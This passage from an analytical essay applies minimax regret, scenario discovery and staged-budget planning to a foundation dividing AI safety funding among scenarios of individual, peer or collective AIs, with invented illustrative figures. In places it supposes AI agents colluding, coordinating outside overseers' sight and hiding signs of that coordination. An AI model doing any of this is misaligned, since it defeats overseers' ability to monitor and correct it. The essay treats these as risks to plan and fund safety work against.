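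Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, so that one extravagant promise has little influence. On the foundation's table, resilience ranks first under this rule both before and after the fifth team applies. The protection is incomplete, because when a planner chooses a set of projects whose costs are summed, removing a project they would have rejected can still change which others they select.

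Anderson and Zachary also prove that any rule that combines regrets continuously, never prefers larger regrets and is unaffected by irrelevant alternatives must amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. The board therefore can't have a regret-based rule of this kind that both avoids reducing to probabilities and is unaffected by rejected applications.

### Who writes the list of scenarios

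In the best-known practical uses of minimax regret, one or two extreme scenarios determine the answer. Britain's electricity system operator uses the method, which it calls "Least Worst Regret", to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. In 2015 it considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a more severe winter. It valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of extra capacity at £49,000.

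Anderson and Zachary found that the recommendation, 47.8 gigawatts, depended only on the two most extreme of the 19 scenarios. Regret from buying too much is greatest in the scenario with the lowest need, and regret from buying too little is greatest in the one with the highest need, so the recommendation balances the two. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

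More generally, when planners choose quantities and regret behaves smoothly enough, the number of scenarios that determine the answer is at most one more than the number of quantities. A board dividing its budget among four investments chooses only three shares freely, since the fourth is whatever remains. At most four scenarios would therefore determine the division, even if its analysts had listed a hundred. More scenarios can matter when the planner makes yes-or-no decisions on separate projects. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which the planner funds nothing, but would choose a different set of projects if any one scenario were removed.

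The operator still uses the rule, but no longer by itself. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which checks the operator's analysis for the government, reported that the operator had added a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts to the minimax-regret result for its year-ahead auction. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) reported another premium of the same size, which the operator added to keep reliability at the level of earlier recommendations because its regret calculation now included fewer scenarios and variations. The panel supported this but wanted clearer criteria. If planners correct the result because they already know how much reliability they want, the rule only partly determines their decision.

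The panel also noted that the operator would suffer some reputational damage from a blackout but pays none of the cost of excess capacity. The panel had no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited this position. A foundation should expect similar pressures, because the researchers best able to describe a dangerous collective are often those who would be paid to study one.

Adding one scenario could change the foundation's choice. Suppose a board member proposes a collective that strikes everywhere at once, so that resilience has no value while the other investments are worth what they would be against an ordinary collective. The largest regret for resilience doubles to 80, tying it for last with group-level work. Single-system and interaction work now tie for first at 60. If the foundation used expected value instead, moving one percentage point of probability from the ordinary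 collective to this one would lower resilience's score by only half a point.

In climate economics, extreme scenarios have made regret-based policies more cautious. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues built 100 models of the climate and the economy, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that does best on average if all the models are equally likely.

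The difference arises mainly because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about 15 times as much in the worst cases. Regret was highest in models where warming does lasting damage to economic growth, though experts disagree about whether it does. A team that left those models out would probably have recommended slower emissions cuts.

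Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the lowest average regret, and it too reached zero in 2050. This is surprising because minimising average regret normally gives the same answer as maximising average payoff. The best payoff in each scenario is the same for every option, so subtracting it does not change the ranking. Part of the explanation may be that the equal-odds policy was not among the 100 candidates. On the foundation's table, single-system work, interaction work and resilience tie on average regret, just as they did on expected value with equal odds. A board that averages regrets still has to decide how likely each scenario is.

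Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that climate economists most often deal with deep uncertainty through a simpler method, sensitivity analysis. They change the model, the scenario or an input and check whether the conclusion still holds. This does not produce a single recommendation. Cai considers maximin often too conservative and minimax regret less so. In one application he reviews, which is close to the foundation's problem, he and two colleagues used minimax regret to decide how much to invest in agricultural research without knowing how population and incomes would change.

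### Using the odds that people do agree on

A board that cannot agree on exact odds may still agree that one scenario is less likely than another. Anderson and Zachary recommend using such agreements. Planners first choose some core scenarios, then add more extreme versions that they consider no more likely than the core ones. For each option, they calculate the highest expected regret under any probabilities consistent with this order, then choose the option with the lowest result.

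Suppose the whole board agrees that a collective that strikes everywhere at once is no more likely than an ordinary one. The worst odds for resilience work then give each a probability of one half, so the expected regret of resilience work is at most (30 + 80) / 2 = 55. Expected regret can still reach 60 for single-system and interaction work and 80 for group-level work, so resilience work again has the lowest maximum. Agreeing on this one comparison is enough to stop the added scenario from overturning the choice, even if the members agree on none of the four probabilities.

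The board can treat its three forecasters in a similar way. If it chose resilience over each forecaster's favourite investment, the loss by that forecaster's own odds would be 11 points for the individuals forecaster, 8 for the peers forecaster and 7 for the collective forecaster. The largest loss for any forecaster would be 14 points with interaction work, 17 with single-system work and 25 with group-level work. Resilience is no forecaster's first choice, but its largest loss is the smallest. With this method, the board would argue about which forecasters to take seriously instead of which extreme scenarios to include, and it could at least ask the forecasters for their reasons.

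## Scenario discovery: finding the conditions under which a plan fails

Expected value and minimax regret both start from a list of scenarios, and the board wrote its list by hand. In scenario discovery, analysts test a plan first and then define a scenario by the conditions its failures have in common.

### Where hand-written scenarios can go wrong

Most scenario exercises about AI start with a few stories. The British government has used an earlier edition of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* to stress test its policies. The think tank CFG (2025) describes five scenarios, including a plateau in AI capabilities and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving systems. Girven reports that a team at RAND has run 52 crisis exercises with policymakers and researchers, each using one of nine prepared scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends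 trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better.

Writing such a story can expose a bad plan. But if a plan fails in one story, we don't know which of the story's details caused the failure, or how many other futures share them.

Writers also tend to divide the possibilities according to their own interests. CFG designed its scenarios to show how assumptions about AI progress and the concentration of power lead to different policy problems. Those assumptions would matter greatly to a competition regulator, but the foundation's interaction work might succeed or fail for other reasons.

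A badly placed dividing line can make a payoff misleading. In the foundation's invented table, single-system work is worth 40 points among peers. Suppose it were worth 65 points when the peers have little in common and 15 when they want nearly the same things. The average would still be 40, but that figure would be off by 25 points in either case.

Water planners have run into this problem. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, discusses research on the Colorado River basin, where models commonly treat all agricultural users as one group, even though neighbouring farmers with similar water rights can differ dramatically in their vulnerability to shortages. Hadjimichael (2026), in *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, argues that traditional scenarios often miss such differences.

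### Setting up the test

An RDM study begins with four lists, together called XLRM. X stands for uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, L for levers (the actions she can take), R for the relationships that connect actions to results, and M for the measures of success. The foundation's lists might look like this.

| List | The foundation's entries |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainties (X) | How similar the AIs' goals are, how much they coordinate, what share of their messages overseers can read |
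| Levers (L) | The share of the budget that goes to each of the four investments |
| Relationships (R) | A simulation that turns a budget and a future into an amount of risk reduction |
| Measures (M) | Points of risk reduction, and regret |

Each of the three uncertainties can range from 0 to 1. Goal similarity is 0 if no outcome would satisfy two AIs at once, and 1 if exactly the same outcomes would satisfy both. When AIs could gain by acting together, coordination is the share of those opportunities they take. The board answered yes or no to such questions when it defined its scenarios, but they are now matters of degree.

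People with a stake in the decision help write these lists. A board member who thinks everything depends on whether overseers can read the AIs' messages can have that added as an uncertainty, instead of raising it as an objection after the study ends.

No simulation of the kind in the third row exists, so this section uses an imaginary one, and all its results are invented for illustration.

The analysts start with a favoured plan, here spending the whole budget on single-system work, and run it in 1,000 futures. They can use a Latin hypercube to spread the futures evenly. They divide the range of each uncertainty into 1,000 equal slices, draw one value from each slice, and combine the values for different uncertainties at random. This puts 100 futures in the lowest tenth of each range. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies scenario discovery to green space and stress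 in cities, describes this as an efficient way to cover all of a model's inputs, though it can take a long time with a complex model.

Next, the board must define failure. Suppose single-system work fails in any future where its regret is more than 40 points. In the original payoff table, it would then fail only if AIs act as a collective. The simulated futures vary much more than the table's three columns, and the plan fails in 240 of them.

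### How the search works

The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It looks for a box, which is a set of limits on the inputs, such as "goal similarity above 0.6". Two numbers describe how well a box captures the failures:

density = failures inside the box / all futures inside the box

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures.

If density is low, the plan often works even when the conditions hold, so the box would give many false alarms. If coverage is low, many of the plan's failures occur when the conditions don't hold. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) points out that machine-learning researchers call density "precision" and coverage "recall". The number of conditions also matters, because a board can discuss two conditions much more easily than eight.

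PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures, so its density is 24 per cent and its coverage is 100 per cent. In a step called peeling, it tries cutting off the tenth of the futures with the lowest values of each input, then the tenth with the highest, and makes whichever cut leaves the highest density.

In the invented run, the lowest tenth on goal similarity contains 4 failures. Removing it leaves 236 failures in 900 futures, a density of 26.2 per cent. The lowest tenth on coordination contains 10 failures, so removing it instead would leave 230 failures, a density of 25.6 per cent. No other cut gives a higher density than these, so PRIM cuts on goal similarity first. It then repeats the comparison with the remaining 900 futures.

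The six-failure difference between the two cuts could be due to chance. This matters little here, because each cut is small and PRIM can still cut on coordination in the next round. With only 100 futures, however, each cut would remove ten futures and perhaps one failure or none, so the choice between cuts would be nearly random.

Arzamasov found that PRIM's boxes depend heavily on chance when there are few runs. His solution is to train a statistical model to imitate the simulation, use it to label many new futures with little computation, and run PRIM on those. This reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75 per cent on average. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* proposes using the boxes already found to choose which futures to simulate next. Needing fewer runs would matter for AI, where a single run might involve thousands of agents.

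After peeling, PRIM can expand a box wherever doing so does not reduce its density, in case an earlier cut removed too much. The methods guide Uncertain Futures explains that analysts can then set aside the futures in the chosen box and search the rest for a second box.

PRIM produces a sequence of boxes, and people choose among them. After about fifteen cuts and some rounding of the limits, the box in the invented run contains 200 futures. Adding a third condition makes the box smaller.

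| Box | Conditions | Futures | Failures | Density (per cent) | Coverage (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All futures | 0 | 1,000 | 240 | 24 | 100 |
| After the first cut | 1 | 900 | 236 | 26.2 | 98.3 |
| Goal similarity above 0.6 and coordination above 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 168 | 84 | 70 |
| The same, and overseers can read less than half of the messages | 3 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 39.6 |

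The third box is probably the most useful to the board because it covers 70 per cent of the failures with two simple conditions. The last box is a more reliable warning but misses most of the failures.

EMA Workbench's software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows the same trade-off, using the results of a study that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010. The study had nine uncertain inputs, such as the total supply of biomass, and 89 of its 882 runs were cases of interest.

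Peeling ended with a box whose density was 1.0, so every run inside it was a case of interest. But the box had six conditions, and its coverage was only about 0.51. An earlier box had four conditions, a density of 0.77 and a coverage of 0.75.

The tutorial then tests the four conditions by repeating the search on ten random resamples of the data. Three of the conditions appeared every time. The fourth, on the cost of cellulosic fuel, appeared nine times but failed a significance test, so the tutorial drops it. The box defined by the remaining three conditions has a density of 0.72 and a coverage of 0.76. The search for a second box found nothing acceptable, so almost a quarter of the cases remained unexplained.

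### Redrawing the line between peers and a collective

Suppose the board counts AIs as a collective only if their goal similarity is above 0.9 and their coordination is above 0.5. In the invented example, about 50 of the box's 200 futures would meet this standard. In the other 150 or so, the AIs would count as peers, but they would have enough in common that single-system work would usually fail.

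For this decision, the important boundary runs through the middle of the peers scenario. A board member who was confident that AIs would never merge into a collective might fund single-system work, but most of the failure conditions in the box could still occur. She would do better to ask how similar the goals of different AIs are likely to be. But even a thousand identical copies would fall outside the box if they never coordinated.

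The line would move if the board changed its definition of failure. If a regret of more than 30 points counted as failure, single-system work would typically fail among peers too, since its regret there is 40 in the original table. PRIM might then find that only coordination mattered, which would put the line between individuals and everyone else. The line would also move for a different plan. Group-level work would fail mostly where AIs hardly coordinate, so its box would cover roughly the opposite corner.

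The board can use scenario discovery to find which differences between AIs matter for a particular plan and standard of success, but not to settle what a collective really is.

We can use the three-condition box to examine whether a more mundane condition, such as overseers' ability to read messages, matters more than the pattern of AI behaviour. Within the two-condition box, the plan fails in 95 of 100 futures when overseers can read less than half of the messages, and in 73 of 100 when they can read more. Reading more messages helps, but the plan still usually fails. We chose these numbers, and a real study could find that reading messages matters more than the pattern of behaviour. If so, the board should sort futures by what overseers can read instead of by whether AIs act as individuals, peers or a collective.

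Once the analysts have found a box, they revise the plan and test it again. Suppose splitting the budget equally between single-system and group-level work fails in 110 of the same 1,000 futures, and only 20 of those are in the box. In most of the other 90, coordination is very low, and the plan fails because half the money now pays for monitoring joint behaviour that hardly ever occurs. The board can accept this new weakness, try another split, or hold some money back until it sees signposts that coordination is increasing.

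### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert applied all of these stages to a real policy question in their climate study. Standard economics favours a carbon price, but a subsidy might also be necessary, because a new technology may spread slowly if every company waits for another to try it first.

The agents in the simulation were producers that chose between high-, medium- and low-emitting energy sources. A producer did not know how well a new technology would perform, but could learn from others that had used it. The technology might also become cheaper as more producers adopted it.

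The carbon tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology had a large enough market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years. In each future, Robalino and Lempert measured emissions at mid-century and total economic output, and used output to calculate each policy's regret.

Subsidies alone and no policy consistently did worse than the tax alone or the combination of tax and subsidy. Scenario-discovery algorithms did not exist yet, so Robalino and Lempert compared the tax with the combination by picking the five uncertain inputs most strongly correlated with emissions and plotting the regret of both policies for all ten pairs of these inputs. Four of the inputs described obstacles to the spread of new technology, such as producers' aversion to risk, and the fifth was the damage from climate change.

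The tax alone did best when the obstacles and the damage were both small, and the combination did best otherwise. Choosing the combination led to little regret in the futures where the tax was better, while choosing the tax led to a lot of regret in the others.

They brought in probabilities only after this, drawing a chart that showed which policy had the better expected result for each pair of probabilities, one for serious obstacles and one for high damage. The combination had the better expected result across most of the chart, so people with quite different estimates of these probabilities could support it.

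Finally, they had a computer search for plausible futures that would contradict their conclusion among the inputs they had not yet examined. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

### Why nobody has done this for AI

Several people have proposed a similar study for AI. An outline circulated online in 2023 suggested simulating governments, companies, civil society groups and users as agents with their own goals. An optimisation algorithm would search for good combinations of policies, and analysts would test them in tens of thousands of futures. Its author called the sketch very rough and did not specify which equations would connect a policy to the risk from AI.

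Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes that someone build a shared model that think tanks could adapt, perhaps with a consultancy's help. She knows of nobody doing this. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use RDM to choose which emergency capabilities to build, looking for ones that are useful in many futures and for cheap protection against the worst futures. Without an explicit method, governments might just react to whichever risk was getting attention. These proposals, like Mengesha's, explain why the method would suit AI, but none of them contains simulation results.

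Part of the reason is practical. Drescher doubts that most think tanks have the capacity to take part, and her consultancy would need founders who understand modelling, policy and administration. A water agency usually has a simulation of its rivers and reservoirs before an RDM study begins, but AI funders would first have to pay for a simulation to be built. RDM practitioners acknowledge that many decision-makers can't afford the method because models are expensive to build.

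Drescher nevertheless gives the idea her highest rating for tractability, because the method is already well tested in other fields. That rating seems too optimistic. She explains RDM with the board game Othello, where a team could try a strategy in billions of simulated games and find that it does badly in the endgame. The team could do this because the rules of Othello are known. For AI, the simulation's designers would have to guess the rules, and experience with RDM would not help them guess correctly.

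Drescher recognises that a shared model could also lead think tanks to miss the same danger if they all relied on versions of it. Think tanks that work separately tend to make different mistakes. Foundations that used the model to divide their grants would run the same risk.

### Models that nobody trusts

A sceptic could say that the board should not run 1,000 futures through a simulation that nobody believes. We have no trusted model of how large numbers of advanced AIs would behave together, let alone of how a grant would change their behaviour. In 1982, the doubters at RAND made the same complaint about combat simulations. Reed points out that even in established fields, analysts often take their model's credibility for granted.

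*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) shows why it is difficult to use existing AIs as the agents instead of guessing the rules. It put seven language models into a game in which two to five companies race to develop AI. Each company could develop slowly and safely, or go faster and risk losing its final reward.

Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game. They found that a model could remember the rules well but still be poor at tracking the state of play or calculating expected payoffs. The models also differed in how they responded to their opponents and to added competitors. A failure box found with one model might therefore disappear with another, and none of these models is the kind of advanced AI that the board is worried about.

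Defenders of RDM reply that analysts can use an exploratory model to compare policies without predicting anything, as Robalino and Lempert did. Lempert also favours using several models. If a simulation with simple rules, one built on language models and one designed by a sceptic all produced similar boxes, the board would have some reason to take the result seriously.

The board cannot avoid using a model, since even its table of twelve payoffs is a very crude model of what safety work achieves. A simulation would at least require its designers to state why single-system work loses value as AIs coordinate more, and a critic could then change that assumption and rerun the simulation.

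These are good reasons to try, but an AI study would lack the historical data that constrained the climate study. Robalino and Lempert could require their simulation to reproduce fifty years of data on economic growth and energy use, and could rule out futures in which technology spread faster than it ever had. No comparable record exists for societies of advanced AIs, so almost no combination of assumptions could be ruled out, and the failures the study found would mostly reflect its designers' guesses.

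For now, such a simulation would be more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for dividing a budget. It could show, for example, that the choice between two investments depends on goal similarity and hardly at all on the number of AIs. Researchers would then know to focus on measuring goal similarity. But a board might trust 1,000 simulated futures more than twelve invented payoffs, even if both were based on the same guesses.

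### The probabilities hidden in the ranges

When the analysts choose which futures to run, they make assumptions about odds, even though RDM is supposed to let the board postpone that argument. An even spread of futures is itself a set of probabilities. In the invented example, the box with high goal similarity and coordination contains 20 per cent of the futures only because of how the analysts sampled them.

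Suppose analysts also vary the number of copies of a model from one to a million. If they spread the futures evenly over that range, 90 per cent of them will have more than 100,000 copies. If they put equal numbers of futures in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), only about 17 per cent will. If large populations are more dangerous, the two choices would produce very different numbers of failures, even though both look neutral.

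Sampling each input separately also assumes that the inputs are unrelated, but AIs with similar goals probably have more reason to coordinate. In the extreme case, where similarity of goals and coordination always rise together, the box would contain 40 per cent of the futures instead of 20, even though the range of each input would be the same.

Tests in other fields suggest this is a real problem. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Julianne Quinn and colleagues compared four ways of generating futures for the Colorado River basin. One centred on recent history, one used climate projections, one used reconstructions of the distant past, and one covered the full range of the other three. The choice affected which uncertainties seemed most important and which water users seemed most secure, so a planner who used only one could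 have monitored the wrong uncertainties.

The effect is not always so damaging. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) describes McPhail and colleagues' study of an imaginary lake. Different ways of sampling changed how robust the options appeared but not their final ranking.

Reed accepts that there is no strictly neutral way to explore the possibilities. He responds by varying the sampling as well and checking whether the conclusions still hold. This can take a lot of computation, since every new sampling design requires new runs.

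Ciullo and colleagues offer a cheaper method, which reuses the original runs and gives each one a weight:

weight of a future = its probability under a new belief / its probability under the original sampling.

The chance that the plan fails is then the sum of the weights of the failed futures, divided by the number of futures. The analysts can repeat this for any number of beliefs without rerunning the simulation.

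Suppose one board member thinks the box has a probability of 50 per cent instead of 20, and has no opinion about which futures within it are more likely. Each future in the box gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each future outside it gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The plan fails in 168 futures inside the box and 72 outside, so its chance of failure is

(168 × 2.5 + 72 × 0.625) / 1,000 = 46.5 per cent.

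If a member gives the box a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of failure is about 13 per cent. If the board will accept a 30 per cent chance of failure, the break-even probability for the box is 28 per cent. The members then only have to agree on whether the true probability is above or below 28 per cent, which is still an argument about odds but a much smaller one than they started with. This also fits Sarma and colleagues' advice to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimise around.

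Ciullo and colleagues applied their method to flood protection along the Po River in Italy and found that the ranking of the measures changed with different beliefs about the uncertainties. In such cases, planners can use the method to see which beliefs lead to which choice, though it does not remove the disagreement.

Weights cannot correct for futures that nobody simulated. If the analysts had never sampled goal similarity above 0.8, no weighting would show what happens there. Weights are also unreliable when a belief puts most of its probability on a handful of runs.

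The simulation may also leave out a cause of failure. In January 2014, a levee on a tributary of the Po failed during a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it, a cause that standard models of levee failure usually omit. Ciullo and colleagues therefore treated the water level at which each levee fails as deeply uncertain, whatever the cause. Analysts of AI could similarly let the value of each kind of safety work vary for reasons their simulation does not explain. Their boxes would probably have lower coverage, because some failures would occur in futures where every listed condition looked safe.

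## Spending in stages, and work that changes which scenario arrives

So far the board has had to spend its whole budget before anyone knows which scenario will occur. It could instead spend part of the money now and hold the rest until it has better evidence.

The individuals forecaster, whose odds for individuals, peers and a collective are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, expects 61 points from single-system work. If she could learn the scenario before spending anything, she would fund whichever investment does best in it. On the invented payoffs, she would then expect

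0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 = 85 points.

The difference of 24 points is the value of information, the most she should give up to learn the scenario in advance. The other two forecasters would gain about as much.

She could get most of this benefit by answering only the easier question of whether AIs will act as individuals. If they won't, she would choose interaction work and expect 64 points from it, because she thinks peers are 1.5 times as likely as a collective. Overall, she would expect 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 64 = 77 points, a gain of 16 out of the possible 24. Research on whether AIs will coordinate could therefore be worth funding even if it cannot distinguish peers from a collective.

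### Assumptions, hedges and signposts

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, whose planners had been extrapolating trends to a single likely future. Planners using the method list the assumptions behind an existing plan and look for those that would require the plan to change significantly if they were false. Dewar's later book of the same title calls these assumptions "load-bearing". The planners then ask which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period.

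If the foundation plans to put everything into single-system work, its plan relies on the assumption that advanced AIs will mostly not coordinate. Planners can respond in three ways to an assumption like this that could prove wrong.

| Response | Meaning | The foundation's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signpost | An observable sign, chosen in advance, that tells the planners to change the plan | Agents from different developers start helping one another without instructions |
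| Shaping action | A step that makes the assumption more likely to hold, or to fail if that would be better | Research on training AIs to refuse secret agreements |
| Hedging action | A step that prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails | Small grants that keep a few group-level research teams going |

Someone who clears a space indoors before a picnic is hedging, because this does nothing to stop the rain.

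Dewar and his co-authors take one of their main examples from Peter Schwartz's account of planning at Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas from the Soviet Union, and prices could collapse if relations improved and the countries dropped this limit. Shell's planners therefore watched for Soviet reformers, and had identified Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible leader of such a change. To hedge, the company cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

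This is only one success, and we don't know how many companies watched equally sensible signposts and gained nothing. Dewar and colleagues accept that short-term results cannot prove that a planning method works. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a rather undemanding test.

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a related method used in Dutch water management, sets out sequences of actions instead of protecting one basic plan. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, explain that each action has a tipping point, where conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its objective. Planners work out beforehand which actions could replace it. For example, the Netherlands plans to enlarge a freshwater channel near Gouda to carry 15 cubic metres per second. If more salt water comes up the rivers,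 planners can enlarge the channel again to carry 24, or build another inlet upstream.

Some early actions make later ones harder or more expensive, so planners compare whole sequences of actions. For example, a foundation that let all its researchers who work on group-level safety leave the field could not easily hire them back when it saw signs that AIs were acting as a collective.

### A staged budget

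Suppose the board spends half its budget on resilience now and holds the other half until the scenario becomes clear. It then spends that half on the best investment for that scenario, but starting late makes the work only 80 per cent as effective. As in the original table, payoffs are proportional to spending, and all the figures are invented.

| | Individuals | Peers | Collective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
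| Resilience now | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Best investment later | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 61 | 57 | 57 |
| Regret | 29 | 23 | 23 |

The staged plan's largest regret is 29 points, compared with 40 if the whole budget goes to resilience at once. Its expected value is 59 points for the individuals forecaster and 57.8 for each of the others. Their favourite investments were worth 61, 58 and 57 points, so by staging the spending the individuals forecaster would lose 2 points, the peers forecaster would lose 0.2, and the collective forecaster would gain 0.8. All three would find this plan much easier to accept than spending everything on resilience, which would lose each of them between 7 and 11 points.

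With diminishing returns, all three forecasters would prefer to wait. If, as before, half the budget buys 70 per cent of an investment's full payoff, the staged plan is worth 82.6 points to the individuals forecaster and 80.9 to each of the others. Spending everything immediately would give them at most 77.7, 76.3 and 74.9 points respectively.

These results assume that the signpost is right. If it pointed to a collective but the AIs acted as individuals, the board would spend its reserve on group-level work, which would add only 4 points to the 25 from resilience. Regret would be 61 points, slightly more than the largest regret from putting everything into single-system work.

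The signpost doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the staged plan yields an average of 58.3 points when the signpost is right. It yields 37.7 when the signpost is wrong, assuming that it is then equally likely to point to either of the other scenarios. If *q* is the probability that it is right, the plan matches the 50 points from spending everything on resilience when

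58.3*q* + 37.7(1 − *q*) = 50.

This gives a *q* of about 0.6. A random guess would be right only a third of the time, so the board needs evidence before it acts. If it never gets any, it can put the reserve into resilience late and finish with 45 points.

The value of the staged plan depends as much on the delay as on the signpost's accuracy. If late work were less than about 60 per cent as effective as work done now, the plan would do worse than immediate resilience spending even with a perfect signpost.

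### What the board could watch for

A good signpost has to be measurable, early enough to act on, and unlikely to miss a change or raise a false alarm. Haasnoot and colleagues add that the people who must act need to find it convincing. They distinguish signposts that track outside forces, such as sea level, from those that track performance, such as flood damage. Sea level often gives an earlier warning because fewer things affect it, but flood damage may persuade more people.

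For the foundation, damage from colluding agents would be a performance signpost, and the rate at which agents coordinate without instructions would track an outside force. In the Dutch programme, average summer river flow gives an earlier signal than extreme flows. Similarly, a steady rise in minor coordination between AIs might be a more useful signal to the board than a major incident, which could come too late.

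Tomašev and colleagues would have overseers look for stable groups of agents and for tasks that only a group can do, and track how hard those tasks are becoming and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. Measuring these things would require access to records from many companies. Agents can also be deleted, restarted or copied, which makes it hard to tell whether a group has lasted.

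These signs would not show whether the AIs were peers or a collective. A market of specialised agents could complete tasks that no member could complete alone, and agents that regularly bought from one another would look like a stable group. The signs could help the board with the easier question of whether AIs coordinate at all, but a team that a company had assembled would show them too, so the board would have to separate such teams from the rest.

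*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops a more direct statistical test of whether a group is more than the sum of its members. In the main experiments, ten AI agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all corrected in the same direction by the same amount, the total would keep overshooting, so they had to develop different roles.

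One of Riedl's measures is

*S* = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*X*ₖ now; *V* next).

Here *V* is the group's total error, *X*ₖ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target, and I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the members' guesses do when the information from each is added up.

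Riedl found little useful coordination in groups of agents given only the rules of the game. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, these differences complemented each other and served the group's goal.

The test needs more work before a funder could rely on it. A thousand copies that always made the same choice could not score above zero, because each copy would give the same information and the formula would subtract it a thousand times. Yet copies that act alike because they reason as one are among the clearest candidates for a collective. The game also gave the agents a common goal, so the results do not show whether AIs with their own goals would adopt a shared one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task was much simpler than the work AI teams now do.

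AIs might also hide the signs. Dewar and his co-authors advise planners to prefer signposts that an opponent would find hard to fake. If the rate of observed coordination fell, AIs might be coordinating less, or they might be hiding it better.

### Whether the warning would come in time

Dewar and colleagues give planners a test of when they can wait. If there will be a warning, planners should ask whether it will leave enough time for the action to work. If there won't be one, they should ask whether they can finish the action quickly enough after the assumption has failed. If the answer is no, they should consider acting now.

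Suppose a collective would become dangerous in 2034. The board needs a year to award grants and the researchers need three years to build a usable detector, so the board must decide by 2030. A signpost that appears in 2032 would come two years too late, even if it were accurate. Haasnoot and her co-authors work backward in the same way to find the latest date for a decision. They also recommend responding to weak, early signals with study and preparation. When the Dutch programme saw signs that sea levels might rise faster than it had assumed, it commissioned more research but did not immediately change its building plans.

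Tomašev and colleagues think that general intelligence could emerge from a network gradually, as agents accumulate skills, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better system for dividing up tasks. The board could follow a gradual change, but a sudden one might come with no warning.

Fast progress in AI makes some work easier to postpone and other work harder to postpone. Automated researchers have already reduced well-measured faults in single models within 48 hours. As this research gets cheaper, money spent on it later could be more than 100 per cent as effective as money spent now. But training specialists still takes years, as does persuading competing companies to adopt a common system of agent identities. Using a single figure of 80 per cent hides this difference. A board that wants a reserve should fund the slow work now and postpone the work it can start quickly.

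The board could also benefit from making late work more effective. Suppose it moves a tenth of its budget from resilience to small teams in each field, which produce nothing directly but can expand quickly. This reduces resilience by 5 points. At equal odds, the board makes up that loss if the teams raise the effectiveness of late work from 80 to about 92 per cent.

A reserve might also go unspent because no signpost is ever clear enough. The Army's planners wanted a way to tell whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and his co-authors thought even UN intervention in seven new conflicts in a row would be ambiguous. The foundation's board could decide beforehand how much evidence it needs before spending the reserve, and set a date after which any unspent money goes to resilience regardless.

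### When safety work changes the odds

Which scenario arrives depends partly on what people build, although the staged plan treats it as something the board can watch but not change. Riedl turned a loose set of agents into a coordinated group with a few sentences of instructions, and developers have far more control when they train a model. Epoch AI expects developers to train agents to work together because this will make the agents more useful.

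Shared models and common protocols would also make a collective more likely. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model may have fewer conflicting aims, and that common protocols make agents easier to combine. They also suggest dividing agent markets into compartments, which would keep AIs more separate. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data.

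Developers may also be able to influence how AIs think of themselves, especially if human ideas of individuality fit AIs as poorly as *The Pando Problem* suggests. *The Artificial Self* argues that AI identities are still incoherent and malleable, partly because models learn mostly from human writing. For example, models sometimes refer to physical actions they have never taken. As models learn more from material produced by other AIs, their answers to questions about what they are may settle, which could leave developers only a limited time to shape them easily. This is plausible, but nobody knows how long that period will last, or whether a model's description of itself determines how it will act towards other AIs.

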